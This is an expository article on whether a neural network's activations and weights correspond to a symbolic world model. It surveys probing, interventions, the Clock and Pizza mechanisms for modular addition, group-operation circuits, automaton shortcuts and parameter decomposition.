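# Comparing a neural network's weights and representations with a symbolic world model

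## What is being compared: a system that learns functions and a description in states

Comparing a neural network with a symbolic world model means asking whether the numbers inside the trained network correspond to a description that a person could write down, such as the squares of a board, the crossings of a street map, or the masses and positions of planets. Researchers examine the network's internals because good predictions alone do not show whether this correspondence exists. A program could predict every next board in noughts and crosses from a lookup table of move sequences. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) consider it unhelpful to say that such a table has a model of the game.

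A neural network contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. It turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by, and training fixes them. The activations are the intermediate results, which change from one input to the next while the weights stay the same. Chris Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, likens the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the contents of memory while the program runs.

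Many of the networks discussed here are transformers trained to predict the next token in a sequence. A token is one item in the sequence, such as a fragment of a word or a move in a game. During training, the network receives the start of a sequence, without any description of what the sequence is about, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

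Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the steps between a transformer's input and its output. A first matrix turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector starts the residual stream, a vector at each position of the sequence that every layer updates. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by some of the layer's weights, computes a result from what it reads, and adds that result to the stream. Attention layers carry information from one position to another, and the layers between them work on each position separately. A last matrix turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

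### A list of states and a learning algorithm

According to *Beyond World Models* (2025), "world model" has no universally accepted definition. In reinforcement learning, it usually means a learned simulator, which the survey *World Models* (2026) describes as representing an environment compactly and predicting how it will evolve. Here, it means a set of states and a rule that assigns inputs to them.

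That second meaning comes from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which defines a world model as a state space $\Phi$ and a state map $\phi$ that takes each input $x$ to a state $\phi(x)$. One of the paper's test cases is a counter that moves along a line. Suppose the line has five positions and the counter starts at position 1. The token R moves the counter one step right, L moves it one step left, and ⊥ leaves it where it is. L cannot occur at position 1, nor R at position 5. The state space is then {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, and the state map takes the sequence R, R, ⊥, L to position 2.

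A world model of this kind rules out some functions. Of the five legal two-move walks, RR ends at 3, R⊥ and ⊥R end at 2, and RL and ⊥⊥ end at 1. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to label these walks with 0s and 1s. Vafa and colleagues call a dataset consistent with the world model when the output depends only on the state, so that $y = g(\phi(x))$ for some function $g$. Walks that end in the same place must then get the same label, so only 2³ = 8 of the 32 labellings are consistent.

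In ordinary usage, a foundation model is a network that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to new tasks. Vafa and colleagues formally define it as a learning algorithm that takes a dataset $D$ of inputs and outputs and returns a prediction function $\widehat{m}_D$, a different one for each dataset. A developer can adapt the model by training it further on $D$ (fine-tuning) or, if it is a language model, by placing the examples in its prompt.

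The world model is a grouping of inputs, and the foundation model is a procedure that turns examples into functions, so one cannot directly equal the other.

The mismatch remains even if we set adaptation aside and look at a single trained network. A tiny network might keep its count in a vector of two numbers that starts at (1, 0). R adds (1, 0), L subtracts it, and the output step reads the first number to decide which moves are legal. If we rotate everything by 45 degrees, the vector starts at about (0.71, 0.71), R adds (0.71, 0.71), and the output step multiplies each number by 0.71 and sums them. Every weight involved has changed, but the network behaves the same way. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating a transformer's residual stream, along with all the matrices that interact with it, does not change what the model does. The transformers that Vafa and colleagues train have streams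 of 768 numbers. A single square matrix acting on such a stream has 589,824 entries, none of which stands for "position 3". The world model's labels are just as arbitrary, since renaming the positions *a* to *e* would leave the model unchanged.

Any comparison needs a translation from the network's numbers to the symbolic model's states, and much of the dispute is about how much freedom to allow in that translation.

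### Probes and interventions

The usual translation is a probe, a small second model that someone trains to guess the state from the activations. For the walk it would go like this:

1. Freeze the trained network and run it on a few thousand walks.
2. At one chosen layer, record the vector in the residual stream after the last move of each walk.
3. Write next to each vector the true position, which the state map supplies.
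4. On part of the walks, fit a simple function (usually linear) that predicts the position from the vector.
5. Score it on the remaining walks, and score the same kind of probe on an untrained network, on the raw input, and on shuffled labels.

A score well above those baselines means that the activations carry information about the position. It doesn't show whether the network uses that information. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare the situation to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

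To find out whether a model uses the information in its activations, researchers intervene by changing some activations while keeping the input the same, then observing the output. The crudest version, ablation, disables some neurons. In Millière and Buckner's explanation of activation patching, the experimenter first runs a language model on "The capital of France is" and stores the activations. The experimenter then runs the model on "The capital of Germany is", and it outputs "Berlin". The third run uses the Germany sentence again, but the experimenter replaces one component's activation with the stored value from the France run. If the probability of "Paris" rises sharply, that component carried information that the model was using.

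A probe can also supply the direction in which to change the vector. Suppose the counter is at position 1, where L is illegal, and the experimenter moves the vector one step along the probe's direction for position. A network that uses the position should now behave as if the counter were at 2. Vafa and colleagues generate their walks by picking uniformly among the legal moves, so the probability of L should rise from near zero to about a third. The test is demanding because the state description predicts a specific change in the network's output.

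Many published interventions use a weaker test. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two simulators of Atari games (world models in the reinforcement-learning sense) and pushed the activations of one of them along the probe's directions, an intervention Zhang calls coarse. The size of the push correlated at 0.96 or more with the size of the change in predictions. This is some evidence that the simulator uses the information the probe found, but a bigger push in an arbitrary direction would probably also change the predictions more. The correlation also doesn't show whether the predicted game continued as it should with the ball in its new position.

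According to Millière and Buckner, mainstream philosophical theories set three requirements for a pattern of activation to count as representing a feature. The pattern must carry information about the feature, it must influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and the system must be able to misrepresent the feature, for instance by representing the counter as 3 when it is 4 and predicting accordingly. A standard probe provides evidence only about the first requirement.

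### What changes when one reads the weights

Neither method examines the weights, although the terminology can suggest otherwise. Vafa and colleagues describe the internal approach as comparing a model's "weight-level representations" with the postulated states. Elsewhere they refer to "parametric representations", but the common method they describe there is to train probes or similar tools on intermediate activations. Research that sounds as if it concerns weights almost always analyzes activations.

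An activation vector shows where the counter is after one particular list of moves. The weights contain the rule for moving it, including what happens at the walls, so someone who could read the rule would know where the counter ends up after lists of moves that nobody has run. Olah makes a similar case for reverse engineering in general, arguing that the space of inputs is far too large to explore, while the parameters are a finite description of the network, if one can understand them. But a parameter describes how earlier activations affect later ones, so its meaning depends on what those activations mean.

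A second difficulty, which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) describe in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, is that a network's parameters form a single vector with no obvious division into parts. They also observe that research had made little progress on how parameters carry out computations. Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each of which reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. It trains these pieces so that only a few matter for any given input and the rest can be removed, wholly or partly and in any combination, without spoiling the output. Those combinations include the ones that an adversarial search finds most damaging. They applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, found pieces with recognisable roles, and edited by hand the part of the model involved in predicting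 emotions.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, reply that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions and that the weights alone do not identify the one the model uses. Even this attempt to read weights at scale therefore relies on activations to choose a decomposition, tying each piece of the matrix to a feature that it reads or writes. They tried this on one matrix in each of three language models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B. In one check, a language model saw five examples, four of which activated a piece, and had to find the odd one out. For a matrix in Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 62% of the time with their pieces and 20% of the time, which is chance, with pieces from the method of Bushnaq and colleagues. These tests measure whether the pieces make sense to a reader, not whether they match a known state map, and ordinary language has no agreed list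 of states to compare with.

### When do activations contain a world model?

Li and colleagues try to say exactly what a successful probe would have to show. Their set-up starts from a world $W$. An observation function $\alpha$ turns the world into input data $X$. The network maps the input to an output $Y$, and they cut it in two at some internal space $Z$, so that $f_1$ leads from the input to the activations and $f_2$ from the activations to the output. Underneath sits $M$, the space of the model's states. A modelling function $\varphi_1$ simplifies the world to a state, and a map $g$ goes from the activations to a state. The activations contain the world model when both routes from the world to the state agree:

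$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

Their worked example is the sentiment neuron. In 2017 Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever trained an LSTM, an older type of sequence network, to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They found a single neuron whose activation predicted, with state-of-the-art accuracy, whether a review was positive. The table compares that case with the walk.

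| Part of the diagram | Sentiment neuron | Walk on a line |
|---|---|---|
| World $W$ | Reviewers and their emotions | The counter and its path |
| Observation $\alpha$ | Writing and collecting reviews | Writing down each move |
| Input $X$ | Text of the review | List of moves |
| Internal space $Z$ | Activations of the neurons | Residual stream at one layer |
| Output $Y$ | Next character | Next move |
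| States $M$ | Sentiment of the writer | Current position |
| Modelling function $\varphi_1$ | A person's label for the sentiment | Looking up the position |
| Map $g$ | Value of one neuron | A linear function of the vector |

Both $\varphi_1$ and $g$ must be simple by a standard the experimenter sets beforehand. If $g$ could be any function, it could do all the computation itself, and its success would be evidence more about the input data than about the network. Even with that restriction, the definition allows trivial cases, so Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude them.

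They call a world model *learned* only if no equally simple function could read the state straight from the input. This condition is hard to meet. In the walk, the position is 1 plus the number of R's minus the number of L's, which is a linear function of the list of moves (if each possible move has its own entry in the input). A linear probe that recovers the position as a number has therefore found information that was already in the input in linear form. Li and colleagues give two less obvious examples. Simple statistics of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of facts about society and geography. Floris Takens proved that, under mild conditions, a long enough series of single measurements of a dynamical system contains a smoothly distorted copy of the system's full state.

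Zhang's Atari measurements illustrate this condition. The score is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. In Breakout, a linear probe inside the simulator IRIS finds the paddle with an $R^2$ of 0.9994, but a linear probe on the raw pixels gets 0.9989, so the paddle result is not evidence of learning. For the ball's horizontal position, the probe on raw pixels gets −1.31, which is worse than guessing the average. IRIS first runs a tokenizer that turns each frame into 16 tokens, and a probe on those tokens already reaches 0.83. The transformer that follows raises this to 0.85. Whether the network learned where the ball is depends on whether the tokenizer counts as part of the network or part of the input.

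The sentiment neuron passes the test almost too easily. Since $g$ is the value of one neuron, the matching function on the input side would be something like the value of one character, and no single character reveals a reviewer's sentiment. Li and colleagues acknowledge that simplicity is hard to compare across two different spaces. As a control, they suggest replacing $f_1$ with a random function and checking whether a probe still succeeds.

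An *emergent* world model is one that the output does not give away either. If the task is to rate sentiment, finding sentiment inside the network is no surprise. For the walk this depends on the length of the line. With three positions the legal next moves differ at every position, so a perfect prediction reveals the state. With five, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves with the same probabilities, and a network that still tells them apart internally is keeping something that its immediate output does not show. (The word does not mean here, as it often does elsewhere, that an ability appears suddenly during training.)

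The third condition is that the world model be *causal*. In the strong version, the state determines the whole output, which Li and colleagues think possible for synthetic tasks and unlikely for something like ChatGPT. The weaker version requires only that the state determine some aspect of the output. When Radford and his co-authors held the sentiment neuron at 0 while the network generated text, human labellers judged the continuations negative; when the neuron was held at 1, the network produced positive ones. The neuron controls the tone without fixing the next character. In 2019, Donnelly and Roegiest questioned the neuron's role in prediction; Li and colleagues regard those results as unclear.

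A world model can also be *local*, holding only for some part of the world. A language model might track the contents of a room in stories of a certain type but not elsewhere. Li and colleagues speculate that local world models are the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

In practice, all these equations hold only approximately. A network that roughly satisfies them may be combining a world model with rules of thumb. In that case, Li and colleagues would say that the world model explains part of the network's behaviour. In a transformer, several layers may also read and rewrite the same information in the residual stream, so an intervention at one layer can fail even though the information matters.

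This question is much narrower than the one Vafa and colleagues ask. The diagram has one fixed network, with one input space and one output, and no dataset $D$ or new task. A network could meet every condition and still, after fine-tuning, return functions that ignore the states.

### Four objections to looking inside

Vafa and colleagues give four reasons for preferring to study how a model learns. Each is a claim about what tends to happen in practice, so particular cases can support it or count against it.

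They begin by saying that the internal mechanisms of large models are hard to understand, and they cite Olah for this. He does expect the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, but he also points out that people often succeed in reverse engineering such programs eventually.

An account of a model's internals may not reflect how the model behaves on new data. Finding the counter's position in the activations during walks of 100 moves does not show what those activations do in walks of 1,000 moves, or after fine-tuning.

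The third objection, which is specific to probes, is that many different state maps may be decodable from the same activations, and a standard probe cannot show which one the model uses. On the five-position line, if the exact position can be decoded, so can a coarser description with only three states (left end, right end and in between). The coarser description is enough to predict the next move, so a probe for the exact position could score perfectly even if only the coarse grouping affected the output. Interventions are of limited help here, because changing the encoded position from 2 to 3 should leave the next-move prediction unchanged under either description.

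Finally, results depend on how one writes the state down. Vafa and colleagues point to Othello, where probes gave different results for two equivalent ways of recording the board. In the walk, the position recorded as a number is a linear function of the moves, but no linear test on the moves can answer "is the counter at 3?" Such a test assigns a number to each move at each place in the list, adds the numbers, and compares the total with a threshold. The walks RR⊥ and R⊥R end at 3, while RRR and R⊥⊥ end at 4 and 2. Place by place, the first pair contains the same moves as the second, so the two pairs have the same combined total and no threshold can separate them. Vafa and colleagues' own alternative, the inductive bias probe, depends only on which inputs share a state, so recoding the states does not affect it.

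## Modular addition and permutations: one function, several mechanisms

Researchers have come closest to reading a rule from a network's weights in small arithmetic tasks. A network that adds two numbers below 113 has only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can test a theory about its weights on all of them. These tasks also show that two networks can give the same output for every input and group the inputs into the same states, yet compute those states by different steps.

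### Equal functions, unequal weights

Even networks that take the same steps need not have the same weights. Each unit in a hidden layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. In the networks discussed here, that function is usually ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The next layer adds up the units' weighted outputs, and the order of the terms doesn't affect the sum. Swapping two units, along with all their weights, therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer of *n* units has *n*! orderings, which is a number with 1,167 digits for the 512 hidden units of the addition network described below.

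The weights of a ReLU network can also be changed continuously without changing the function it computes. One can multiply a unit's incoming weights and constant term by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. For example, a unit with incoming weight 3 and outgoing weight 2 computes 2·ReLU(3x), and a unit with weights 1 and 6 computes 6·ReLU(x). These are equal for every x; both are 30 when x is 5 and 0 when x is −5. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that this rescaling fails for activation functions such as the sigmoid, although reordering the units works for any activation function.

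*A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) states that "parameter space is not function space" and traces the question of how the two relate back to the early 1990s. Because they differ, we should not expect a particular weight to mean anything. A claim about weights is worth making only if it would still be true after shuffling and rescaling the units.

### Adding numbers by turning a circle

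In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) made claims of that kind about a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers, *a* and *b*, modulo 113, outputting the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. Its input is the tokens *a*, *b* and an equals sign, and it scores each of the 113 possible answers. They trained it on 30% of the pairs. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the others until, after about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

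The state map here sends each pair of numbers to its sum modulo 113. The correct output is the state, so finding the state near the output would not be surprising. Nanda and colleagues wanted to know how the weights compute the sum from the pair.

Their answer is that the network treats numbers as angles. The arithmetic is easier to follow modulo 7, so take 5 + 4, which is 9 and leaves a remainder of 2. One seventh of a full turn is about 51.4°, which puts 5 at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. The network holds the cosine and sine of each angle:

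- 5 becomes (−0.2225, −0.9749)
- 4 becomes (−0.9010, −0.4339)

It then combines them by the identities for the sum of two angles:

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B = 0.2005 - 0.4230 = -0.2225$$

$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B = 0.8784 + 0.0965 = 0.9749$$

The point (−0.2225, 0.9749) lies at 102.9°, the position of the number 2. Wrapping around from 9 to 2 needs no extra step, because a full turn returns to the same point.

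To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate *c* the cosine of the angle between *c* and the computed point. The right answer gets 1, but its neighbours score well too. A second circle on which each number takes up two sevenths of a turn has different near misses, so adding the scores widens the gap:

| Candidate answer | Score, one seventh of a turn per number | Score, two sevenths per number | Total |
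|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With 113 numbers a single circle would be nearly useless as a way of choosing, since the best wrong answer would score 0.998. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives this imprecision as the reason for running several circles at once. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined used five, on which each number takes up 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 parts in 113 of a turn. These are its key frequencies. Its score for candidate *c* is roughly

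$$\sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}.$$

Fitting the five coefficients explains 95% of the variation in about 1.4 million scores, one for each pair of inputs and each candidate answer.

A good fit to the outputs could be a coincidence, so the evidence from inside the network is more interesting. Nanda and colleagues examined the weights at both ends of the computation. The matrix that turns the input numbers into vectors has 128 rows, and each row can be plotted as a wave over the numbers 0 to 112. They measured the strength of each frequency across all the rows combined. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong, and later parts of the network made real use of only five. (Rotating the residual stream, as Elhage and colleagues describe, would not change this measurement, because it mixes the rows without changing their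 combined strength at each frequency.) At the output end, a product of two weight matrices maps the 512 hidden units to the 113 scores. This product could contain 113 independent patterns, but it almost exactly equals a matrix with only ten, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies. The difference is less than 0.55% of the product's size.

To check the middle step, the multiplication, Nanda and colleagues measured activations along ten directions among the hidden units, which they obtained from the output weights. Along the cosine direction for frequency 14 they found 44.6 times cos·cos minus 43.6 times sin·sin, which is the identity above with a coefficient of about 44. Across the ten directions, the predicted formula explained between 93% and 98% of the variation. This is better evidence than an ordinary probe gives, because a probe is fitted to find whichever direction best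 predicts the state, whereas the network's output weights had already fixed these directions.

They also tested their explanation by altering the network's computation. Removing any one key frequency from the scores made the network perform much worse, while removing everything except the key frequencies lowered its loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, by 70%. Deleting the ten directions from the hidden units' activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than giving every answer the same probability. Replacing 433 of the 512 hidden units with the formulas fitted to them raised the loss by only 3%. The other 79 units fitted the formulas less well and were left unchanged, so the claim to have fully reverse engineered the network is slightly overstated. The explanation is still about as complete as any produced for a trained transformer.

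Knowing the mechanism let the researchers watch it form. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, performance on unseen pairs did not improve, but the loss computed from the key frequencies alone began to fall, and performance on the training pairs came to depend on those frequencies. Then the memorised solution faded and accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply. Someone who looked only at outputs would have dated the learning thousands of passes too late. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of internal measure most completely.

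### The same sums without multiplication

The identities for adding angles multiply a function of *a* by a function of *b*. Attention can do this because it weights information from one token by a number computed from another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested what happens without this variable weighting. They trained two networks to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention gave every token the same fixed weight. Both learned the task and arranged the numbers on circles.

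Zhong and colleagues argue that the network with fixed attention starts by averaging the two points. Modulo 7, the midpoint of the points for 5 and 4 is at 231.4°. Doubling that angle gives 462.9°, or 102.9° after a full turn, which is again the angle for 2. The numbers 0 and 2 also add up to 2, and their midpoint is at 51.4°, directly opposite the first. All pairs with the same sum modulo 7 have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the disc divides into slices, each paired with the one opposite. Zhong and colleagues call this method the Pizza and the earlier one the Clock. Finding which pair of slices a point lies in requires absolute values but no multiplication of the inputs, and ReLU units produce absolute values easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

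With $w$ for the angle that each number takes up, the two methods score a candidate as follows:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.90 for 5 and 4. The numbers 6 and 3 also add up to 2 modulo 7, but they sit nearly opposite each other, so the factor is 0.22 and the Pizza's signal is much weaker.

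Zhong and colleagues tested this difference by cutting each network's embeddings down to a single circle and comparing the fixed-attention network's scores with the two formulas. The Clock formula explained about 75% of the variation in the scores, and the Pizza formula about 99%. With one circle, the fixed-attention network got 32.8% of sums right, and its mistakes occurred at particular values of *a* − *b*. With three circles it got 91.4% right, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The network with ordinary attention got every sum right with three circles. Zhong and colleagues also checked whether small changes to the two input vectors affect a score in the same way, as they must if only the average matters. The similarity was 99% for the fixed-attention network and 33% for the other.

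No probe for the sum would distinguish these two networks. Both place the inputs on circles and compute the correct remainder, so they map the same pairs to the same state. The same world model fits both equally well because it does not specify how the state is computed.

Researchers now disagree about whether the Clock and the Pizza are really different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of networks, grouped the hidden units by frequency, and examined each group's values before ReLU. With both fixed and ordinary attention, two dimensions captured nearly all the variation, and the points filled a disc, as expected for the Pizza. They found the same disc in a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock. They think the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. When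 a network receives its two input vectors side by side instead of added together, the points need four dimensions and form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. But flattening that torus produces the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count all these networks as one family.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken et al., 2025) describes the shared method more abstractly, as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem says, for instance, that the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 5 identify a number below 15. The number 59 is prime, so it can't be split into smaller factors in this way. But a circle of frequency 15 repeats every 59/15 = 3.93 numbers, so a unit that responds strongly to some number also responds to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. The unit therefore sorts numbers roughly by their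 remainder modulo 4. Several of these rough sortings, with different spacings, together identify one answer. The paper found this pattern in both a Pizza network and a Clock network.

These results don't contradict each other as much as the papers' titles suggest. Zhong and colleagues measured the scores and how they respond to the inputs, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured what reaches the hidden units. Two networks can be alike on one of these measures and differ on the other. Whether they then use one algorithm or two depends on how much detail a description of the algorithm has to preserve, and nobody has fixed that in advance. A loose enough description would fit any network. The terminology is also unsettled. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the network of Nanda and colleagues as using the Clock.

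### Composing permutations

Order doesn't matter in addition, since *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a*, but it often matters when rearranging objects. Swapping the first two of three cards and then the last two gives a different arrangement from doing the swaps in the opposite order. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects, combined by doing one after another, form a group called S₅. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone. A network can learn S₅ as it learns addition, by taking two rearrangements as input and outputting the single one that has the same effect.

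*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai et al., 2023) proposed that networks learn every such task by the same method, of which the circles are a special case. The method uses representations in the mathematical sense, not patterns of activation. A representation assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the operations. For addition, the matrices can be rotations of a circle. For permutations of five objects, the simplest choice is a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones that records where each object goes. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for *a* and *b*, multiplies them, and compares the result with each candidate *c*.

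The comparison multiplies the product by the matrix that undoes *c* and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. For matrices of zeros and ones, this total is the number of objects that end up where they began. The total is 5 if *c* is the right answer, because undoing it returns all five objects to their places, and at most 3 if *c* is wrong, because at least two objects are then out of place.

Chughtai and colleagues reported mixed evidence on whether different networks learn the same thing. The networks learned solutions from the same family, but which members of the family each one used varied randomly. Four networks trained on addition modulo 113 from different random starts used frequencies 16, 30 and 56; 43, 49, 52 and 53; 19, 25, 33 and 56; and 11, 12 and 18. The predicted formula also fit some networks better than others. It explained between 95% and 98% of the variation in the scores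 of those four networks, but 59% for one network trained on S₅, even though the predicted matrices accounted for more than 99.9% of the variation in that network's input and output weights.

That gap leaves room for another mechanism that uses the same weights, and Stander and colleagues described one in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). They reverse engineered networks with a single hidden layer trained on S₅ and on the rearrangements of six objects, and concluded that the networks use subgroups and cosets. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one, such as the 24 rearrangements of five objects that leave object 2 in place. A coset is a shifted copy of a subgroup, such as the 24 rearrangements that send object 2 to place 4.

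A few hidden units could use cosets to check whether applying *b* and then *a* sends object 2 to place 4. It does if *b* sends object 2 to the place from which *a* fills place 4. Suppose *b* sends object 2 to place 5. If *a* fills place 4 from place 5, the difference between the two places is 5 − 5 = 0. If *a* fills it from place 1, the difference is 1 − 5 = −4. A pair of ReLU units can compute the absolute difference, and any nonzero value counts against all 24 candidate answers that send object 2 to place 4. Enough of these checks rule out every wrong answer, and the network never has to multiply two matrices.

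The two accounts disagree about the middle of the network, but the near-perfect fit that Chughtai and colleagues found in the weights is what we would expect under either one. A table that lists where each rearrangement sends object 2 consists entirely of entries from the matrices of zeros and ones, so weights that hold such tables would pass the test for those matrices almost perfectly. The remaining question is what the hidden units do with the entries.

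Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, took a step towards joining the accounts of Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues. They found a structure they call a ρ-set circuit, where ρ is the usual letter for a representation. A ρ-set is a finite set of vectors that the representation's matrices only shuffle among themselves. These matrices are central to Chughtai and colleagues' account. The operations that leave one of the vectors in place form a subgroup, and those that carry it to a particular other vector form a coset of that subgroup. Stander and colleagues described their networks in terms of such subgroups and cosets.

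Wu and colleagues also tested their explanation more strictly, by turning it into a mathematical guarantee of the network's accuracy that takes less computation than running the network on all 14,400 pairs. An explanation that leaves out something important gives a useless guarantee, such as "at least 0% correct". For S₅, theirs took about a third of the time of an exhaustive check and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they had trained. They could not obtain a meaningful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone, which shows that both were incomplete. More than half of the networks still lack a guarantee that strong, even though they have only one hidden layer and the task involves one of the best-understood structures in mathematics.

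### Eight symbols in eight steps or in three

The networks so far combine two operations. A board game or a taxi ride involves a long list of them, and the natural symbolic description is a finite automaton: a list of states, and a rule that takes the current state and the next symbol to the next state. The counter on a line is one example. Another has three objects, A, B and C, in a row, with the symbol *x* swapping the first two places and *y* the last two. For the sequence *x y x y y x x y*, the automaton makes eight updates:

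ABC → BAC → BCA → CBA → CAB → CBA → BCA → CBA → CAB

One can also work out the answer without knowing the order of the objects at intermediate steps. Suppose L moves the first object to the end and R moves the last object to the front. Then *x* followed by *y* has the effect of L, and *y* followed by *x* has the effect of R.

| Round | What gets combined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *xy*, *xy*, *yx*, *xy* | L, L, R, L |
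| 2 | LL, RL | R, no change |
| 3 | R and no change | R |

Applying R to ABC gives CAB, as before. All the combinations within a round can happen at the same time, so a transformer could use one layer per round, and a thousand symbols would take ten rounds.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu et al., 2022) showed that such shortcuts exist very widely and that ordinary training finds them. For many automata, the number of layers need not grow with sequence length. The construction uses Krohn–Rhodes theory, which breaks an automaton down into simpler ones.

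After three symbols the true order is CBA, but the calculation in blocks doesn't use that order to compute the final answer. Suppose an experimenter finds CBA in the activations at the third symbol, changes it to another order, and checks the final answer. The change would affect the answer in a network that updates step by step, but it might do nothing in one that combines blocks, even though that network has the correct state at every position where someone asks for it. A failed intervention is therefore evidence against the step-by-step rule, but it gives little evidence about whether the states are there.

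*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) looked for these mechanisms in language models trained or fine-tuned to predict where each object ends up after a series of rearrangements. It found no evidence of step-by-step simulation. Instead, the models learned one of two methods. One closely resembles the combination in blocks. The other first determines whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which is easy, and then uses blocks to find the final arrangement. In the example above, the number of swaps is eight, which is even, so only ABC, BCA and CAB remain possible. With five objects, knowing whether the number is odd or even cuts 120 possibilities to 60. Models that relied on blocks from the start tended to learn faster and generalise better. Training a model on a suitable intermediate task first could push it towards either method.

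Both methods are limited because fixed-depth shortcuts exist for rearrangements of three or four objects but probably not for five. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) explains why. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in the complexity class TC⁰. Tracking five objects over sequences of any length is as hard as any problem in the class NC¹, which most researchers believe is larger than TC⁰. Fixed-depth shortcuts for five objects should therefore work at the lengths a network trained on and fail at longer ones. This limit matters in practice because many other tracking tasks, including simulating any finite automaton, reduce to rearranging five or more objects.

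Experiments are consistent with this. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, rewrote the task as computer code that occasionally prints some of its variables, so that a model could learn it by ordinary next-token prediction. Suitable linear recurrent networks, which update a state vector at each symbol much as an automaton updates its state, learned the task, but transformers still failed. A language model can get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps, since each written step gives it another pass through its layers. Even so, *Learning to Read Events* found that when ten models were tested on five documents describing 1,000 room swaps, three solved all five by reasoning alone and five solved at most one.

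### Taking the weights apart without knowing the answer

Every successful analysis of weights so far has depended on someone who already knew the relevant mathematics and spent a long time looking for it. Nanda and colleagues say their analysis took a lot of manual effort. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find a network's parts automatically when nobody knows what to look for.

The earliest version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, splits the network's weights into components that add up to the original and lets only a few of them act on each input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes the selection rule as keeping the components that contribute most and switching off the rest. This takes a lot of computation because each component is as large as the network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduces the computation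 by splitting each matrix into the pieces described earlier, each with one input direction and one output direction. A small helper network learns to predict which pieces an input needs, and training tests the prediction by weakening the remaining pieces by random amounts. The method recovered known mechanisms in toy models, though these were only slightly larger than the networks used before.

The 2026 method of Bushnaq and colleagues replaced many of the random tests with a search for the most damaging combination. It was the first to cover a whole language model, the four-layer model with 67 million parameters. It divided 24 matrices into 9,972 working pieces, of which 205 are needed on average at each position in the text. The pieces do not reproduce the model exactly. With only the needed pieces switched on, the prediction loss rose from 2.71 to around 3, a level that the original model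 had reached after roughly a tenth of its training. The damaging combinations found by a short search changed the output moderately, and those found by a search eight times longer wrecked it. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete resistance to such searches would not necessarily be desirable.

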